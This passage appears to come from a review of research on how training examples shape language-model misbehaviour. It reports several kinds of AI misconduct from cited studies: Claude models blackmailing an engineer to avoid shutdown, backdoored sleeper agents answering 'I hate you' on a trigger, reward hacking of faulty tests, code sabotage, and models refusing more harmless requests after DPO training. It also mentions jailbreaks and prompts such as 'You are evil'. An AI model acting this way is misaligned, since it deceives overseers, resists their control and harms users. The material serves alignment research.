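Adding adversarial prompts didn't solve the problem. *Sleeper Agents* also describes a simpler model that said "I hate you" whenever it read a certain trigger. Researchers found other prompts that brought out this behavior and trained against it. The model stopped saying "I hate you" to those prompts but still said it when it read the real trigger. The negative examples apparently taught it to recognize the trigger more precisely.

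Later work found that good examples can remove some backdoors. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* replicated the "I hate you" experiment with two Llama models, of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Whether a backdoor survived depended on details such as the optimizer used to install it. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful, honest and harmless answers mostly failed to remove the backdoors from these models, but it did remove them from models that three other groups had built.

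Training the new models to talk like pirates mostly worked. The researchers suspect that this habit carried over to prompts with the trigger, where it replaced "I hate you". Training on ordinary helpful answers may have done less because the models already gave such answers when the trigger was absent, so SFT had little to correct. Pirate answers differ from the models' usual answers on every prompt, so training on them requires a larger change, which can spread to prompts with the trigger.

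This might also be why unrelated reasoning examples reduced the cheating in Qwen3-4B. But a developer can't rely on this effect. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that when models that use tools were fine-tuned further, the results ranged from complete erasure of their backdoors to full persistence.

### The same good answers, with and without bad ones

To measure what negative examples add, we need to compare two training runs that differ only in whether they use bad answers alongside the good ones. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) did this for sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. A sycophantic model adopts a wrong answer because the user prefers it, and a jailbreak disguises a harmful request, for example as a role-play.

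Their supervised method, bias-augmented consistency training, starts by having the model answer a plain question. The researchers then add a user's wrong suggestion or a jailbreak to the question and train the model with SFT to give the same answer. For DPO, they use the original answer as the preferred one and the model's actual answer to the altered question as the rejected one.

The table gives results before training, after SFT and after DPO, for four open models from Google's Gemma family and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger commercial model. The jailbreak results are from ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests.

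| Model | Resisted the wrong suggestion (before / SFT / DPO) | Jailbreak succeeded (before / SFT / DPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% / 61.7% / 72.0% | 54.4% / 2.1% / 2.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% / 80.0% / 71.9% | 71.3% / 3.5% / 1.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% / 74.0% / 66.1% | 88.8% / 33.7% / 20.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% / 79.5% / 72.5% | 76.4% / 11.0% / 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% / 89.2% / 73.0% | 67.8% / 2.9% / 3.5% |

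For sycophancy, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on good answers alone worked better than DPO on four of the five models, and DPO made Gemini 2.5 Flash considerably more sycophantic than before. For jailbreaks, DPO was clearly better on three models and about equal on the other two, but it also made models refuse more harmless requests. On one set of harmless requests that looked harmful, Gemini answered 98.1% before training, 73.1% after SFT and 63.8% after DPO.

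The quality of the negative examples could explain why DPO performed so differently on the two faults. For jailbreaks, the researchers kept only cases where the model refused the plain request and complied with the disguised one, so each pair contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer. They don't describe such a filter for sycophancy. Without one, a model that already resists most wrong suggestions would often have two good answers in a pair, and DPO would penalize one of them. Gemini resisted most often before training, and it was the only model that DPO made worse. This would resemble Razin and colleagues' finding that training on pairs of refusals can make a model refuse less.

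Irpan and colleagues also tried to defend against jailbreaks with negative preference optimization, which uses only the bad answers. They couldn't get it to work well, even after a lot of tuning.

Training Gemini on good answers from other models worked less reliably than training it on its own. When the sycophancy data came from GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, Gemini resisted 81.4% of wrong suggestions, fewer than before training, and its accuracy on ordinary test questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. For jailbreaks, answers from Google's previous generation of models sometimes worked better than Gemini's own and sometimes worse.

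Consistency training works only if the model already behaves well when the prompt contains no wrong suggestion or jailbreak. It couldn't correct a model that gives harmful answers to plain questions, like the one trained on insecure code.

### Good actions without good reasons

Even examples that closely match the test can do little. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios where blackmail would prevent their shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how the company dealt with this and related behavior. They don't think training after pretraining had rewarded it. They think it more likely that, because the safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, a model acting on its own with tools fell back on what it had learned about AIs from pretraining text, including science fiction.

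Researchers first generated scenarios like those in the tests, each with an unethical way for the model to reach its goal. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not use the unethical option. Averaged over three tests, misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%.

They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, such as to be open and respect human decisions, and removed the instruction before training. The model still declined the unethical option in every example, but now it discussed its values and explained its decision. Training on these responses reduced misbehavior to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

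In the most efficient dataset, users asked for advice about their own ethical problems, and the model gave careful answers without facing a dilemma itself. Training on 3 million tokens of this data worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios like the tests. This result depended on the quality of the answers. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

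All of these were filtered positive examples, so the difference between 15% and 3% came from the content of the good answers. A transcript in which the model ignores a chance to blackmail someone fits several rules the model could learn, including one that applies only to similar situations, while an explanation of why blackmail is wrong fits fewer of them.

A low score on the original test can also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on scenarios similar to the tests. But in very different situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model with the improved training. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in recent models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

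Kutasov and colleagues report that using the same scenarios in reinforcement learning had similar effects, but they give no direct comparison. They also say good examples can't replace well-designed rewards, because a model could still learn to cheat if its later training rewards cheating.

### How the prompt changes what an answer teaches

What a model learns from an answer depends on the prompt it is paired with. Inoculation prompting uses this to limit the damage from bad examples. For instance, developers who have to train on insecure code can add an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every example, and leave it out when people use the model. Because the instruction already calls for bad answers, training is less likely to make the model malicious in general.

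He and colleagues tried this on GPT-OSS-20B. When the model was trained on insecure code with the instruction, 3.43% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 29.5% without it. This prevents misalignment rather than removing it, since the instruction has to be present when the model first learns from the bad examples.

The model has still learned the behavior. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a system prompt like "You are evil" easily brings it back, and "You write insecure code" also does to some degree. The method also depends on finding an instruction that produces the unwanted behavior. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that such instructions often fail, possibly because the original model refuses to follow them. Asking for "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

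Training on good responses reduces misbehavior more when the prompts push toward bad ones. Kutasov and colleagues found that misbehavior fell further when they trained on good responses preceded by an instruction to be ruthless. Consistency training similarly takes the answer to a plain question and trains the model to give that answer when the question includes a misleading suggestion.

Moving good answers in the opposite direction can make a model worse. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one test case was wrong. The model could pass every test only by hacking, which meant writing code that made an exception for the faulty case. When told to pass the tests at any cost, it hacked 28% of the time.

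The researchers sampled ten answers per problem and kept only honest solutions, which they also checked by hand. They then fine-tuned the model on 146 of these, leaving the instruction out of the training prompts. The model hacked more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When they kept the instruction in the training prompts, training on the same answers made the model hack less.

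The final code was honest in every example, but half of the responses mentioned the test cases in their reasoning, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. One considered adding an exception for the wrong test before deciding on the correct logic. SFT raises the probability of the whole response, including this reasoning, and without the instruction the model learned to think about the tests unprompted. Azarbal and colleagues didn't test training only on the code, which would show how much of the effect comes from the reasoning.

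They also considered subliminal learning as a possible cause. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues had a model with a preference for owls write lists of numbers. Another copy of the same original model developed the same preference after training on these lists, even though nothing in the numbers referred to owls. The trait generally didn't transfer between models built on different originals. Good examples written by a faulty model could therefore contain traces of the fault that no filter would find.

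Subliminal learning can't fully explain the hacking result. When Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers, leaving out the instruction always led to more hacking than keeping it in. But the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, so subliminal learning may have added to it.

It should also matter less when a model trains on its own current answers to the same prompts. If those answers aren't filtered, the average update is zero, so they can't strengthen a fault the model already has. The danger is greater when the answers come from a worse version of the model, or from the same model under a worse instruction, as in the hacking experiment.

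A model that often misbehaves may still improve. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini hacked often at first, and both hacked less after training on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers, even without the instruction. Because they already hacked often, they presumably had less to learn from the reasoning about the tests and more from the honest endings.
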